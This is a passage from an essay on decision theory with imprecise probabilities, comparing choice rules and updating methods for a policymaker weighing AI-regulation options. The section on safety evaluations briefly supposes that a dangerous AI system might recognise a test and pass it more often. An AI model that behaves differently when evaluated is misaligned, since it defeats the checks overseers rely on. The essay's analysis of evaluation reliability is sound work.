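min L(d, p) > max L(e, p),

where the minimum and maximum run over every p in the range. In words, d goes only if its best case is worse than the rival's worst case. The lowest worst case in the table is Strict's 410, and no policy has a best case anywhere near as bad as that. Interval dominance therefore removes nothing. It keeps None, although every member of the credal committee prefers Light, because it compares None at a probability of 0.1% with Light at a probability of 90%. It even keeps Clumsy, though Troffaes avoids that result by first discarding any option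 that does worse than a rival whatever happens. He recommends interval dominance mainly as a quick first screen. For n options it takes 2n calculations of a best or worst case, whereas maximality takes n² − n, which is 10 against 20 here, and anything that interval dominance removes would fail the stricter rules too.

Maximality, the rule that Walley favoured, compares options at the same probability. It removes d if there is a single rival e such that

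L(e, p) < L(d, p) for every p in the range.

The option None is eliminated because Light does better at every probability above 0.05%. Clumsy is eliminated because Strict beats it by 10 + 100p. Medium remains because no other option beats it across the whole range of probabilities. It does better than Strict when p is below 5% and better than Light when p is above 19.95%.

E-admissibility, which is Levi's rule, keeps d only if there is some p in the range such that

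L(d, p) ≤ L(e, p) for every rival e.

Medium fails this test. It beats Strict below 5%, but Light is better still in that range. It beats Light above 19.95%, but Strict is better still there. Between those two points it loses to both, so only Light and Strict remain. The definitions of maximality and E-admissibility differ mainly in the order of "for every rival" and "for some probability". *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of such rules, explains that an option can pass the maximality test with a different probability function for each rival. Under maximality, one committee member can defend Medium against Strict and another can defend it against Light, whereas E-admissibility requires a single member who can defend it against every rival.

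### Rules that pick one option

Gamma-maximin picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value. In terms of loss, this is the option with the smallest max L(d, p), which is Strict, at 410. Gamma-maximax, the best-case rule, picks the option with the smallest min L(d, p), which is Light, at 0.9.

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where the regret of d at p is L(d, p) minus the lowest expected loss that any option has at p. Light's largest regret is 310.1, at 90%, where Strict has the lowest expected loss. Strict's largest regret is 49.5, at 0.1%, where Light has the lowest. The largest regrets for None, Medium and Clumsy are 490, 170 and 100, so the rule picks Strict. A policymaker who used the midpoint of her range would also pick Strict.

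The answers change with the range, and each rule responds to different parts of it.

| Rule | Options left, 0.1% to 90% | 0.01% to 90% | 0.1% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | All five | All five | All five |
| Maximality | Light, Medium, Strict | None, Light, Medium, Strict | Light, Medium, Strict |
| E-admissibility | Light, Strict | None, Light, Strict | Light, Strict |
| Gamma-maximin | Strict | Strict | Strict |
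| Best-case rule | Light | None | Light |
| Minimax regret | Strict | Strict | Medium |

If the lower bound falls to 0.01%, the None policy is no longer ruled out, because 0.01% is below Light's threshold of 0.05%. The lower bound doesn't affect the choice under Gamma-maximin, because every policy in the table has its highest expected loss at the top of the range.

Minimax regret depends on both ends of the probability range. With an upper bound of 25%, the largest regrets are 50.1 for Light, 49.5 for Strict and 40 for Medium, so the rule picks a policy that no member of the committee thinks is best. Yet the rule would reject Medium if either Light or Strict were the only alternative. Against Strict alone, Medium's largest regret is 40 and Strict's is 9.8. Against Light alone, Medium's is 39.7 and Light's is 10.1. Medium wins when all three are available because Strict has a large regret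 relative to Light at the bottom of the range, and Light has a large regret relative to Strict at the top.

Many theorists regard this dependence on the menu as a defect, but the economist Klaus Nehring defends it in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009). He argues that a rational person who doesn't know the probabilities aims for a robust choice, one that does reasonably well across the possible probabilities, and that an option's robustness depends on the other options available. Medium, for example, is never the best policy, but with an upper bound of 25% it is never more than 40 worse than the best.

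Troffaes proves that, in every decision, the best-case rule picks an E-admissible option, every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. A Gamma-maximin choice is also always maximal, but it need not be E-admissible. The table cannot show this because all its policies do worst at the same end of the range. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give a simple case in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Option f pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, option g pays the reverse, and option h pays 0.4 either way. The event's probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst expected value is 0.25 for both f and g, so Gamma-maximin picks h. E-admissibility rules out h because either f or g is worth at least 0.5 at every probability, while maximality allows all three.

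### Choosing by lottery

Suppose the policymaker can toss a fair coin and adopt Light if it lands heads and Strict if it lands tails. Her expected loss is then

½(0.1 + 800p) + ½(50 + 400p) = 25.05 + 600p.

Medium's is 40 + 600p. The coin toss is better than Medium by 14.95 at every probability, because on average it removes the same 40% of the risk but costs 25.05 instead of 40. Any lottery that gives Strict a chance between about 45.2% and 80.2%, and Light otherwise, also beats Medium throughout her range.

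If such lotteries are among her options, maximality also removes Medium and so agrees with E-admissibility. No lottery could remove Light or Strict, because each is the best single policy at some probability, and a weighted average of policies can't do better there than the best of them. Walley proved more generally that the two rules keep the same options if the decision-maker can use any mixture of her options and the credal set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary.

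Schervish and colleagues show that the condition about the boundary is necessary. Their example has three possible states and three options, and the options all tie at exactly one probability function, which gives the states probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. That function lies on the edge of the credal set. One of the options is E-admissible if the set includes that function, but not otherwise. Maximality gives the same answer in both cases, even when mixtures are available. The difference matters for theories about which beliefs a person's choices can reveal, but it doesn't affect the policymaker, whose range includes its endpoints, 0.1% and 90%.

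Lotteries also help under minimax regret. A lottery that gives her Strict with a chance of about 86% and Light with a chance of about 14% lowers her largest regret from 49.5 to about 42.7. Lotteries don't help her under Gamma-maximin, because any chance of getting Light raises the expected loss at 90%.

Few legislatures would choose between Strict and Light AI regulation by lottery. A government might get a similar effect by applying Strict to half of all developers and Light to the rest, provided that each policy had half its costs and benefits when applied to half the developers, which may not hold in practice.

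### The dispute between maximality and E-admissibility

If lotteries aren't available, someone has to decide whether Medium is a reasonable choice. Neither camp can accuse the other of an obvious mistake, because Schervish and colleagues prove that maximality, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin never require a person to prefer each bet in a finite set to not betting when the bets together guarantee a loss.

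Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defends E-admissibility with a pair of examples. In the first, one gamble pays $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, a second gamble does the reverse, and the third option is to refuse both. The person's probability for the hypothesis runs from 0 to 1. Refusing is never best, because both gambles have an expected value of $5 at a probability of one half, and one of them is worth more at any other probability. In the second example, each gamble wins $45 or loses $55, so refusing is best when the probability is near one half. E-admissibility forbids refusing in the first example and allows it in the second, while maximality allows it in both.

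Levi concludes that maximality ignores information about how much better one option is than another. The policy table supports this. If Medium cost 20 instead of 40, it would be the best policy for every committee member who puts the probability between about 10% and 15%. Maximality treats the two cases alike because it keeps Medium at any cost up to 49.8. E-admissibility removes Medium once its cost exceeds 25.05, the average cost of the coin toss between Light and Strict.

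His underlying principle is that a person who is unsure which probability function to use should still use one she hasn't ruled out. He says that just as she shouldn't judge a claim true if she has ruled it out, she shouldn't judge an option acceptable if it isn't best under any probability function she permits. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that a rational choice has to be best by some single standard, since that is more or less what is in dispute.

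According to Levi, Walley thought it reasonable to assume that mixtures of the available options are also available, which would make the disagreement mostly a matter of wording. Levi rejects this assumption, even though it would favour his own rule. He thinks choices that include every mixture are the exception, and adds that if all choices were like this, nobody could ever face just two options.

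The philosopher Seamus Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015), also denies that mixtures should matter when they aren't available, but he sides with maximality. He would say that if the policymaker has only five policies to choose from, it shouldn't count against Medium that it would lose in some larger set of options. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, shows that among choice rules that satisfy a continuity condition, the ones that amount to E-admissibility are exactly those that also satisfy a "mixing" requirement. This requirement roughly forbids choosing an option that mixtures of the others would exclude, so a defender of maximality has to reject it.

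There may be an argument for E-admissibility that doesn't use lotteries. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, consider a person who is deciding about one matter and has indeterminate beliefs about an unrelated one. They show that, on a strong reading of "unrelated", her choices about the first matter must follow E-admissibility. Most people are undecided about many things unrelated to AI, so the argument could apply to their decisions about AI. However, it depends heavily on the strong reading, which a supporter of maximality could reject.

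Bradley's own argument against E-admissibility uses a consistency condition, which he illustrates with a restaurant menu. If a diner would choose steak from a menu of steak and fish, and from a menu of steak and chicken, she should be willing to choose it when all three are available. E-admissibility violates this condition. Medium is acceptable when the only alternative is Light or the only alternative is Strict, but not when all three are available. Levi accepts this consequence. He says that choosing an E-admissible option does not commit the chooser to thinking it best under every permissible function, so there is no single ranking that her choices must match.

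The policy example supports Levi on this point. Medium is acceptable when the only alternative is Light, because it is better at the high probabilities in the credal set, and when the only alternative is Strict, because it is better at the low ones. When all three are available, Strict is better than Medium at the high probabilities and Light is better at the low ones, which seems a good reason to stop accepting Medium. Bradley himself excuses a rule from a different consistency condition because options can be good in different ways, and a similar excuse seems to work here.

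Bradley claims less for maximality than Levi does for E-admissibility. He distinguishes rules that endorse the options they keep from rules that only reject the others, as a vegetarian might cross the meat dishes off a menu without recommending everything else. On his view, passing maximality is necessary but not sufficient for a choice to be reasonable. Bradley and Levi therefore agree that None and Clumsy are unreasonable, and Bradley need not say that Medium is a good idea. A policymaker can avoid the dispute by choosing Light or Strict, which both rules allow.

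Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose a compromise between E-admissibility and maximality. Different committee members can defend an option against different rivals, but only if those members' probabilities are close together. The decision-maker sets the permitted distance. At zero the rule is the same as E-admissibility, and at a large enough distance it becomes maximality. Only a member at 5% or below can defend Medium against Strict, and only one at 19.95% or above can defend it against Light, so Medium survives only if she permits a distance of about 15 percentage points. That seems a lot to permit for a policy that nobody thinks is best, though the proposal gives no particular cutoff.

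### Whether permissive rules leave too much open

E-admissibility, the stricter of the two rules, still permits both Light and Strict, one of which costs 500 times as much as the other. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes that calculating a single value for new information under such rules requires a further convention for choosing among the options they permit. The philosopher Jon Williamson makes a more basic complaint, that imprecise credences lead to paralysis.

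The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that imprecise probabilities are meant to represent incomparable options, so it is no objection that they do. Being undecided in this way differs from being indifferent. If the policymaker thought Light and Strict exactly equal, cutting the cost of Strict from 50 to 49 would be enough to make her choose it. Instead, the cut leaves her undecided, because Light is still much better under the members with low probabilities. The reply shows that her indecision makes sense, but not how she should vote.

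Bradley adds that moderate imprecision often leaves only one permissible option. If the range ran from 15% to 90%, both maximality and E-admissibility would leave only Strict. Even with the extreme range of 0.1% to 90%, the rules reduce five policies to three or two.

A harder complaint is that permissive rules keep options that are worse than an alternative at almost every probability in the set. Bradley's example uses a coin of unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny sum whatever happens. Hardly anyone would take the second bet, but maximality and E-admissibility both allow it because it is better if the coin never lands heads. The policymaker's option None is in the same position when the lower bound is 0.01%. At that probability it costs her 0.08 less than Light, but at 90% it costs her 179.9 more.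 Minimax regret excludes both the second bet and None because it depends on the size of the differences as well as their direction.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) shows that picking freely among acceptable options can produce an unacceptable plan. Suppose the policymaker has to leave instructions for a deputy before she knows which of two bills will come up. The first offers a choice between Light and Strict. The second proposes the earlier rule that costs 10, which is worth having only if p is above 5%. Under E-admissibility, every answer to either bill is acceptable by itself. But if she tells the deputy to choose Strict on the first bill and reject the rule on the second, no single probability supports both instructions, since Strict requires p to be at least 12.5% and rejecting the rule requires it to be at most 5%. If she applies E-admissibility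 to the whole plan, the plan is unacceptable, because each probability in her credal set gives some other plan a higher expected value.

Pettigrew and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person who regards the choice she will face as independent of the facts she is uncertain about. She has to plan as if she had picked one function from her credal set, and the result often also rules out telling the deputy to toss a coin over whatever the rule leaves open. Maximality has the same consequence when she might face a wide enough variety of choices. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how this differs from the view that a person may adopt any of several exact credences. When she judges individual choices, she can still find Light and Strict incomparable, which nobody with exact credences would do, but this is a smaller difference than supporters of credal sets might have hoped for.

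Jansen and colleagues suggest another way to choose among E-admissible options, by measuring how much of the credal set each is best on. The result depends on the scale. In the policymaker's range, Light is best over about 12 percentage points and Strict over about 78, which seems a strong argument for Strict. Measured in odds, however, Light is best over a 142-fold increase and Strict over only a 63-fold one. A credal set doesn't weight the probabilities it contains, so nothing in her beliefs makes percentage points the right unit.

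### Whether cautious rules let the worst member decide

Gamma-maximin gives the policymaker an answer, but bases it on a single probability in her range. If her range is 0.1% to 90%, she chooses exactly as she would if she were sure the probability was 90%. The cost of Strict could rise from 50 to nearly 150 and she would still choose it, even though the expected loss from the whole risk is only 1 at the bottom of her range. Troffaes observes that the rule usually selects a single option even for someone who knows nothing, whereas under maximality and E-admissibility the number of acceptable options can only shrink as her beliefs become more definite.

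The worst case can also be a poor guide. In Bradley's coin example, the bet on a single toss is worth nothing if the coin never lands heads, while the bet on ten heads is still worth its tiny guaranteed sum. Gamma-maximin therefore requires the bet on ten heads, which maximality only allows.

Pettigrew and colleagues go further and argue that Gamma-maximin undermines itself. Their example uses Ellsberg's urn, which holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. In one choice, a person can have £10 if the ball drawn is red, or £11 if it is black and £1 otherwise. In another, she can have £10 if it is black or yellow, or £11 if it is red or yellow and £1 if it is black. Under Gamma-maximin she takes the £10 bet both times, since the chances of winning it are known. Now suppose a fair coin will determine which choice she faces, and she must plan for both beforehand.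 Whatever colour the ball is, always taking the £10 bet is worth £5 on average, and always taking the other bet is worth £6. If she uses Gamma-maximin to choose a plan, she will therefore plan to take the other bet each time, even though Gamma-maximin recommends the £10 bet when each choice is considered separately.

A defender can reply that these are special cases and that the rule offers a valuable guarantee. If she adopts Strict, no member of the committee expects a loss above 410, and no other policy in the table can match that. She can want this protection without believing that the probability is 90%. However, the guarantee covers only expected losses, not actual ones. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) argues that Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all average over outcomes, and so may accept a known but severe risk. All three treat a 0.1%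 chance of losing 1,000 as equivalent to losing 1 for certain. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe deserves more weight than that has to assign it a larger loss or use a rule that is also cautious about outcomes.

Levi responds by using the worst case only as a tie-breaker. The policymaker first removes every option that isn't E-admissible and then, if she wants, picks the remaining option with the best worst case. This leads her to Strict, as Gamma-maximin does, but for a different reason. Levi denies that the procedure is pessimistic, because the policymaker has already used all her beliefs about the probabilities and is now appealing to a secondary value. She could appeal to a different one instead. The procedure also avoids the odd choice in the example from Schervish and colleagues, because it removes option h before comparing worst cases.

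Adding the tie-breaker creates another kind of inconsistency. Bradley describes a choice between a bet that pays £10 if a coin lands heads and a certain £3. Both are E-admissible if the coin's bias is unknown, and the tie-breaker selects the £3. Now add a bet that loses £1 on heads and wins £8 on tails. The certain £3 is no longer best at any probability, so it drops out, and the tie-breaker selects the £10 bet over the new one. The person has switched from the £3 to the £10 bet because of an option she doesn't take. Bradley thinks this makes Levi's combined procedure worse than E-admissibility alone.

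Minimax regret is a less one-sided form of caution than Gamma-maximin because it counts waste at the bottom of the range as well as danger at the top. Both rules pick Strict for the policymaker's actual range, where Strict's maximum regret is less than a sixth of Light's. With a range of 0.1% to 20%, minimax regret picks Light, while Gamma-maximin still picks Strict. Bradley thinks minimax regret deserves more attention, although it violates both consistency conditions he illustrates with menus.

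All these rules depend heavily on the extremes of the credal set. A single member below 0.05% makes None permissible again under maximality and E-admissibility, and a single member above 12.5% makes Gamma-maximin pick Strict, however many others disagree. The policymaker's choice between Light and Strict therefore depends heavily on who belongs on the committee. Maximality, E-admissibility, Gamma-maximin, the best-case rule and minimax regret would all select Light if she had evidence that brought the top of her range below 12.5%, and Strict if she had evidence that raised the bottom above 12.5%.

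## How evidence changes a credal set

Whether evidence can move the policymaker's whole range to one side of 12.5% depends on how someone with a credal set learns. A person with a single probability function learns by conditioning. After learning that E is true, she gives every claim the probability she previously gave it on the assumption of E. The standard rule for a credal set discards any function that gave E zero probability and conditions each of the others on E to form the new set.

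The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so the bottom of her range, 0.1%, is 1 to 999 and the top, 90%, is 9 to 1. Suppose a member of the set regards E as K times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is if none is coming. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = K × old odds.

Suppose an AI company reports an incident, and K is 10 for every member of the credal set, so the report multiplies each member's odds of catastrophe by 10. The range of probabilities moves from 0.1–90% to about 1–98.9%. It widens by about eight percentage points, even though every member is updated on the same evidence and moves in the same direction.

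### A range that moves without narrowing

Percentage points are a poor guide to what has happened. The odds at the top of her range are 8,991 times the odds at the bottom, and multiplying both by ten leaves that ratio alone. In logarithms,

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log K,

so every member moves the same distance. As long as the members agree on K for each piece of evidence, the range slides along the scale of log-odds and its width there never changes, however much evidence arrives.

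The range doesn't have to narrow to settle a decision, however. It only has to slide past a threshold.

| Shared evidence | New range | Policies left by E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% to 90% | Light, Strict |
| Favours catastrophe by 10 | 1% to 98.9% | Light, Strict |
| Favours catastrophe by 150 | 13.1% to 99.9% | Strict |
| Against catastrophe by 10 | 0.01% to 47.4% | None, Light, Strict |
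| Against catastrophe by 70 | 0.0014% to 11.4% | None, Light |
| Against catastrophe by 20,000 | 0.000005% to 0.045% | None |

Once the evidence favours a catastrophe by a factor of more than about 142, the lowest probability in the credal set is above 12.475%, and Strict beats Light under every probability in the set. Maximality gives the same answers as E-admissibility, except that it also permits Medium whenever Light and Strict are both permitted.

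Reassuring evidence is less decisive. Evidence that favors no catastrophe by a factor of about 63 lowers the top of the range below 12.475%, which rules out Strict. But it also lowers the bottom, and a factor of just over 2 is enough to take the bottom below 0.05%, where None does better than Light. Evidence strong enough to rule out Strict, the expensive policy, therefore reopens the question of whether to do anything. Ruling out Light as well takes a factor of about 18,000.

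Few single observations are that strong, but the factors from independent observations multiply. Two findings that each favour a catastrophe by a factor of 12 together favour it by a factor of 144, provided they are independent given whether a catastrophe is coming. Evidence from years without a catastrophe accumulates much more slowly. If all members of the credal set assign equal probability to each of the next 70 years, given that a catastrophe occurs within them, then K is 1 − t/70 after t quiet years. On that assumption, None becomes acceptable after about 35 years, but Strict stays acceptable for almost 69.

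Evidence narrows the range in log-odds only if its Bayes factor, K, is larger for the member with the lowest credence than for the member with the highest. Suppose the incident has a K of 100 for the member at 0.1% and a K of 2 for the member at 90%. They move to 9.1% and 94.7%, and the ratio of their odds falls from 8,991 to about 180. The concerned and skeptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration looked for roughly this kind of evidence when they sought questions that might bring their forecasts closer by 2030, and they found little.

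### Belief inertia

A range from 0% to 100% doesn't change with inconclusive evidence. A member at 0% or 100% stays there whatever the evidence, and the members in between still fill the whole gap after updating. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Leaving out the two endpoints makes little difference because, for any inconclusive evidence and any probability between 0% and 100%, some member started at a probability extreme enough to end up there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this didn't trouble Walley. He thought total ignorance was a trivial state that naturally led to trivial conclusions, and that people who start close to it can still learn.

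In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, the philosopher Vallinder thinks the problem goes much further. His example is a coin of unknown bias that lands heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. Almost anyone would conclude that the coin is close to fair. But if a credal set includes every possible opinion about the bias, its range for the probability of heads on the next toss is still 0% to 100%, because some members started out so lopsided that 1,000 tosses barely changed them. Joyce accepts this result. He argues that someone who knows nothing about the coin also has no settled view of how the tosses should change her mind, and so "cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance".

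Joyce also mentions, but doesn't endorse, a way out for people with less strict standards. They could exclude members that rule out some range of possible biases, and members whose initial probability for heads is too close to 0 or 1. Vallinder proves that this doesn't work. Suppose the initial range for heads is 10% to 90%. One member might start with a probability of 87.5%, weighted as if it came from 3,500 heads in 4,000 imaginary tosses. Adding the 1,000 real tosses, 500 of them heads, makes 4,000 heads in 5,000, or 80%. Whatever the tosses show, every value in the initial range is still some member's probability for heads afterwards. More tosses would eventually bring any particular member close to the observed frequency, but the set always contains others that move more slowly.

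Vallinder suggests that learning becomes possible if the set limits the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails. A ratio limit can't be enough, since the member with 3,500 imaginary heads and 500 imaginary tails has a ratio of only seven to one. The set has to limit the number of imaginary tosses. If members can have at most two, split in any proportion, the range for heads starts at almost 0% to 100% and narrows to 49.9% to 50.1% after the 1,000 real tosses. This supports Walley's remark about starting close to total ignorance. Bradley (2022) likewise argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

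Somebody has to choose the limit, though, and Vallinder mainly argues that people who adopt credal sets out of respect for the evidence aren't entitled to make such choices. On their view, a person's set should contain all and only the probability functions compatible with her evidence. Before she has any evidence, almost every function is compatible with it, so her range for any claim that evidence could bear on runs from 0% to 100%. She could narrow it by learning an event's objective chance, but she can't work that out from observed frequencies, as the coin shows. She could infer the chance from a physical symmetry, but only if she were already confident in the physics that makes other factors irrelevant. She could also defer to an expert, but he would have faced the same obstacles, and she would need some way to become confident in his expertise. Vallinder concludes that she would keep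 a range of 0% to 100% for every claim that her evidence doesn't logically prove or refute. She could still say that four heads in a row are more likely than five, but she would lose many other ordinary comparisons.

The philosopher Susanna Rinard responds to inertia by denying that total ignorance is ever a legitimate state of belief. On her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, narrower sets are enough to describe people's beliefs, even if the description is sometimes incomplete. That seems right for the policymaker, who has heard plenty of arguments about AI and whose range excludes the extremes. But the policymaker then has to defend 0.1% and 90% as judgments about which opinions are reasonable. If they were simply the limits that the evidence allows, Vallinder's argument would push them out to 0% and 100%. Vallinder suggests that how firm a conclusion to draw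 from limited evidence is partly a matter of taste.

Some philosophers would rather change the updating rule so that it discards members that gave the evidence too low a probability. Suppose the incident at the AI company had a probability of 50% if a catastrophe was coming and 5% if none was. With a cutoff of 5%, every member stays in the set and the bottom of the range rises to 1%. With a cutoff of 10%, every member below 11.1% is discarded and the bottom rises to 56%, so choosing that cutoff would in effect mean choosing Strict. Vallinder points out that under this rule the order in which evidence arrives can affect the result, and the set can end up empty. He is more hopeful about giving members weights that change with the evidence, though if the weights behaved like probabilities, the set would turn back into a single number.

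A policymaker who doesn't want to wait for evidence could also pick a single number from her range. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue that a concern for accuracy gives her no reason not to, but that it does rule out moving from an exact credence to a range without new evidence. They judge credences by the guesses those credences permit when a person has to choose between two answers. If the credences in her set disagree about which answer is more likely, she may give either, so picking one of them permits only guesses she could already make. Widening an exact credence would permit guesses that she thinks are less likely to be true. If rationality allowed both moves, she could go from 10% confidence in intelligent aliens to a range of 0% to 100%, and then to 90%, without learning anything.

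However, accuracy doesn't determine which number she should pick. She could settle on 2% and choose Light, while a colleague with the same range and evidence settled on 50% and chose Strict.

### Dilation

New information can also widen a range. In dilation, the range for an event widens no matter which result a person observes, and this can happen even if she began with an exact probability.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of the policymaker's sight. An imaginary informant can see the coin and also knows whether a catastrophe is coming. He tells her only whether the claims "heads" and "catastrophe" have the same truth value, meaning that both are true or both are false. All the members of her credal set give heads a probability of 50% and regard the coin as unrelated to AI. For a member that gives catastrophe a probability of p,

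P(same) = ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

P(heads | same) = ½p / ½ = p

P(heads | different) = ½(1 − p) / ½ = 1 − p.

If the informant says "same", her credence in heads goes from exactly 50% to a range of 0.1% to 90%. If he says "different", it goes to a range of 10% to 99.9%. Her range for catastrophe doesn't change in either case.

Each member of the credal set is updated in the ordinary way. If a catastrophe is very likely, "same" is good evidence of heads, and if it is very unlikely, "same" is good evidence of tails. The policymaker has no settled view of how likely a catastrophe is, so she has no settled view of whether the answer is evidence of heads or tails.

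Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe dilation as "a uniform loss of precision". In a paper published the year before, they worked out which credal sets are prone to it. If an observation widens the range of probabilities for an event in both directions whatever its result, then each result must raise the event's probability under some members of the set and lower it under others. Dilation is certain if, for each result, the probability falls under a member that gives the event its lowest probability and rises under one that gives it the highest. In the coin example, 50% is both the lowest and the highest probability of heads, so it is enough that each result raises the probability under some members and lowers it under others. An observation that is irrelevant to the event under every member can't cause dilation.

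The philosopher Roger White used a similar example in 2010 to argue against imprecise credences. In his version, someone who knows whether a claim is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin to hide which side is heads, then tosses it. An onlooker with no idea whether the claim is true sees the coin land with the claim facing up. Under the standard updating rule, her credence in heads goes from 50% to a range of 0% to 100%. White finds this hard to believe, since what she saw seems to give her no evidence about whether the coin landed heads.

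White also appeals to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Roughly, if a person knows what credence she will have after responding rationally to new evidence, she should have that credence now. White's onlooker knows that her range for heads will be 0% to 100% whichever side lands up. By Reflection, it should also be 0% to 100% before the toss, which is absurd for a coin she knows is fair.

This argument doesn't strictly apply to the policymaker, because the two possible answers give her different ranges for heads. But if her range for catastrophe were 10% to 90%, either answer would give her a range of 10% to 90% for heads, so the objection still needs an answer.

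Joyce replies that the two later states of belief are complementary. The members of the set that give heads a high probability after "same" are those that gave catastrophe a high probability, while after "different" they are those that gave it a low one. The range for heads may be the same in both cases, but the sets of functions differ, so there is no single future state for Reflection to apply to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that each member satisfies Reflection separately, since 50% is the average of p and 1 − p.

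In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey is not satisfied with this reply. He imagines a man who can't remember who came to his party, but is 30% confident that Amanda was there and 70% confident of each of Becky and Carl. A friend has promised him one clue tomorrow. He will learn either that Amanda and Becky both came or both stayed away, or that Amanda and Carl did. In either case his credence that Amanda came will be 50%, so it should surely be 50% today, even though the two possible future states link her with different people. Topey thinks the difference between Joyce's two states is equally irrelevant.

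He also objects to Joyce's claim that a person's attitude to heads after "same" differs from her attitude to heads after "different". After "same", she must have the same attitude to heads as to catastrophe, and after "different", the same attitude to heads as to no catastrophe. So if Joyce is right, and the answer taught her nothing about the catastrophe, she must have had different attitudes to catastrophe and no catastrophe from the start, which seems wrong if she had no evidence either way.

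A defender of credal sets can probably accept this. Even when the two ranges match, a member that gives catastrophe 90% gives no catastrophe 10%, so the two claims were never interchangeable within the set. The party example is more troublesome, but it differs from the coin because the man's present 30% is not the average of the credences he expects to have, whereas each member of the policymaker's set meets that requirement. Some of the strangeness may also have nothing to do with imprecision. The Encyclopedia mentions Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum's suggestion that learning that two claims are either both true or both false has unintuitive effects even on exact credences.

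### When free information is worth refusing

Dilation conflicts with a result about the value of information. In 1967, Good proved that someone who has exact credences and maximises expected value should never expect free information to make her decision worse, since she can ignore it if it doesn't help. Levi and Seidenfeld responded by sending him an example of dilation.

Suppose the policymaker can take a bet that wins 60 if the informant's coin landed heads and loses 40 if it landed tails. Before she hears from him, the bet has an expected value of 10 under every member of her credal set. Afterwards, its lowest expected value is −39.9 if he said "same" and −30 if he said "different". Under Gamma-maximin she would refuse the bet in both cases, so she should be willing to pay up to 10 not to hear his answer. E-admissibility allows her to take or refuse the bet after either answer. If she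 follows Levi and breaks the tie by choosing the option with the best worst-case expected value, she refuses.

If the policymaker's credence were any single member of the set, she would not turn the informant away. With a 90% credence in catastrophe, for example, she would take the bet after "same" and refuse it after "different", which is worth 25 on average instead of 10. The loss comes from the rule she uses to get one choice from the whole set after she hears the answer. If she can commit beforehand to taking the bet whatever she hears, the information does no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bradley and the philosopher Katie Steele for the view that Good's result can be partly preserved for imprecise credences.

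### Safety evaluations of unknown reliability

Suppose a government pays for a safety evaluation, a test of whether an AI system is dangerous. The evaluation ends in either an alarm or an all-clear, and has the same probability q of being right whether or not a catastrophe is coming. An alarm then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by q/(1 − q), and an all-clear divides them by the same factor.

If the members agree that q is 99%, the factor is 99. An all-clear then rules out Strict, but an alarm raises the bottom of the range only to 9%, so Light and Strict both remain options. Both results would settle the choice between them only if q were above about 99.3%.

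The value of such a test also depends on p. Suppose q is 99.5%, and measure the test's value at each p by how much it lowers the expected loss if the policymaker chooses the best policy after updating that p on the result. The value is about 0.2 at the bottom of her range and 3.4 at the top. It peaks at 43 where p is 12.475%, because Light and Strict are equally good there and the result makes the most difference. At a price of 0.1, the test is worth buying for every p in her range, and at 50 it is worth buying for none. At a price of 10, it is worth buying only if p is between about 3% and 77%, so she again needs a further rule to decide.

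The test's reliability, q, may also be uncertain. Suppose q ranges from 50%, which would make the test useless, to 99.5%, and the credal set has a member for every combination of p and q in their ranges. After an alarm, the bottom of the probability range is still 0.1%, because the result changes nothing for members with q at 50%. After an all-clear, the top is still 90% for the same reason, while the bottom falls far enough to make None acceptable. So neither result can settle the choice between Light and Strict, and no price above zero is worth paying for the test according to every member.

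An all-clear may even be evidence of danger, because a dangerous system might recognise the test and pass it more often than a harmless one would. If q could be anything from 10% to 90%, an alarm and an all-clear both widen the range for catastrophe to between 0.011% and 98.8%. Here dilation affects the probability on which the policy depends. Before the evaluation, Light does better in expectation than None under every member of the credal set. After it, E-admissibility permits None whatever the result, so an official who wanted to do nothing could make that permissible by commissioning the test.

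She can prevent this by deciding in advance which policy will follow each result. Under every member of the credal set, always adopting Light has a lower expected loss than always adopting None, so E-admissibility rules out the plan to do nothing. She might also do better to spend the money on checking the test first, perhaps by trying it on systems that engineers have deliberately made unsafe. If q were at least 99.5% under every member after those trials, an alarm would leave Strict as the only admissible policy, and an all-clear would rule Strict out. Every member would also have to treat the trials as representative of the real case, since a system that can recognise an evaluation may behave differently from one with a planted fault.

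## Arguments for using one number instead

A policymaker with a single probability for AI catastrophe could always rank two policies and would never have a reason to refuse free information. No test result could dilate her probabilities. Elga argues in his 2010 paper that rationality requires exact credences, because no acceptable rule connects imprecise ones to action. His view allows that two people with the same evidence may be entitled to different exact credences.

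### Elga's two bets

Elga imagines someone who offers two bets on an event, one straight after the other.

- Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't.

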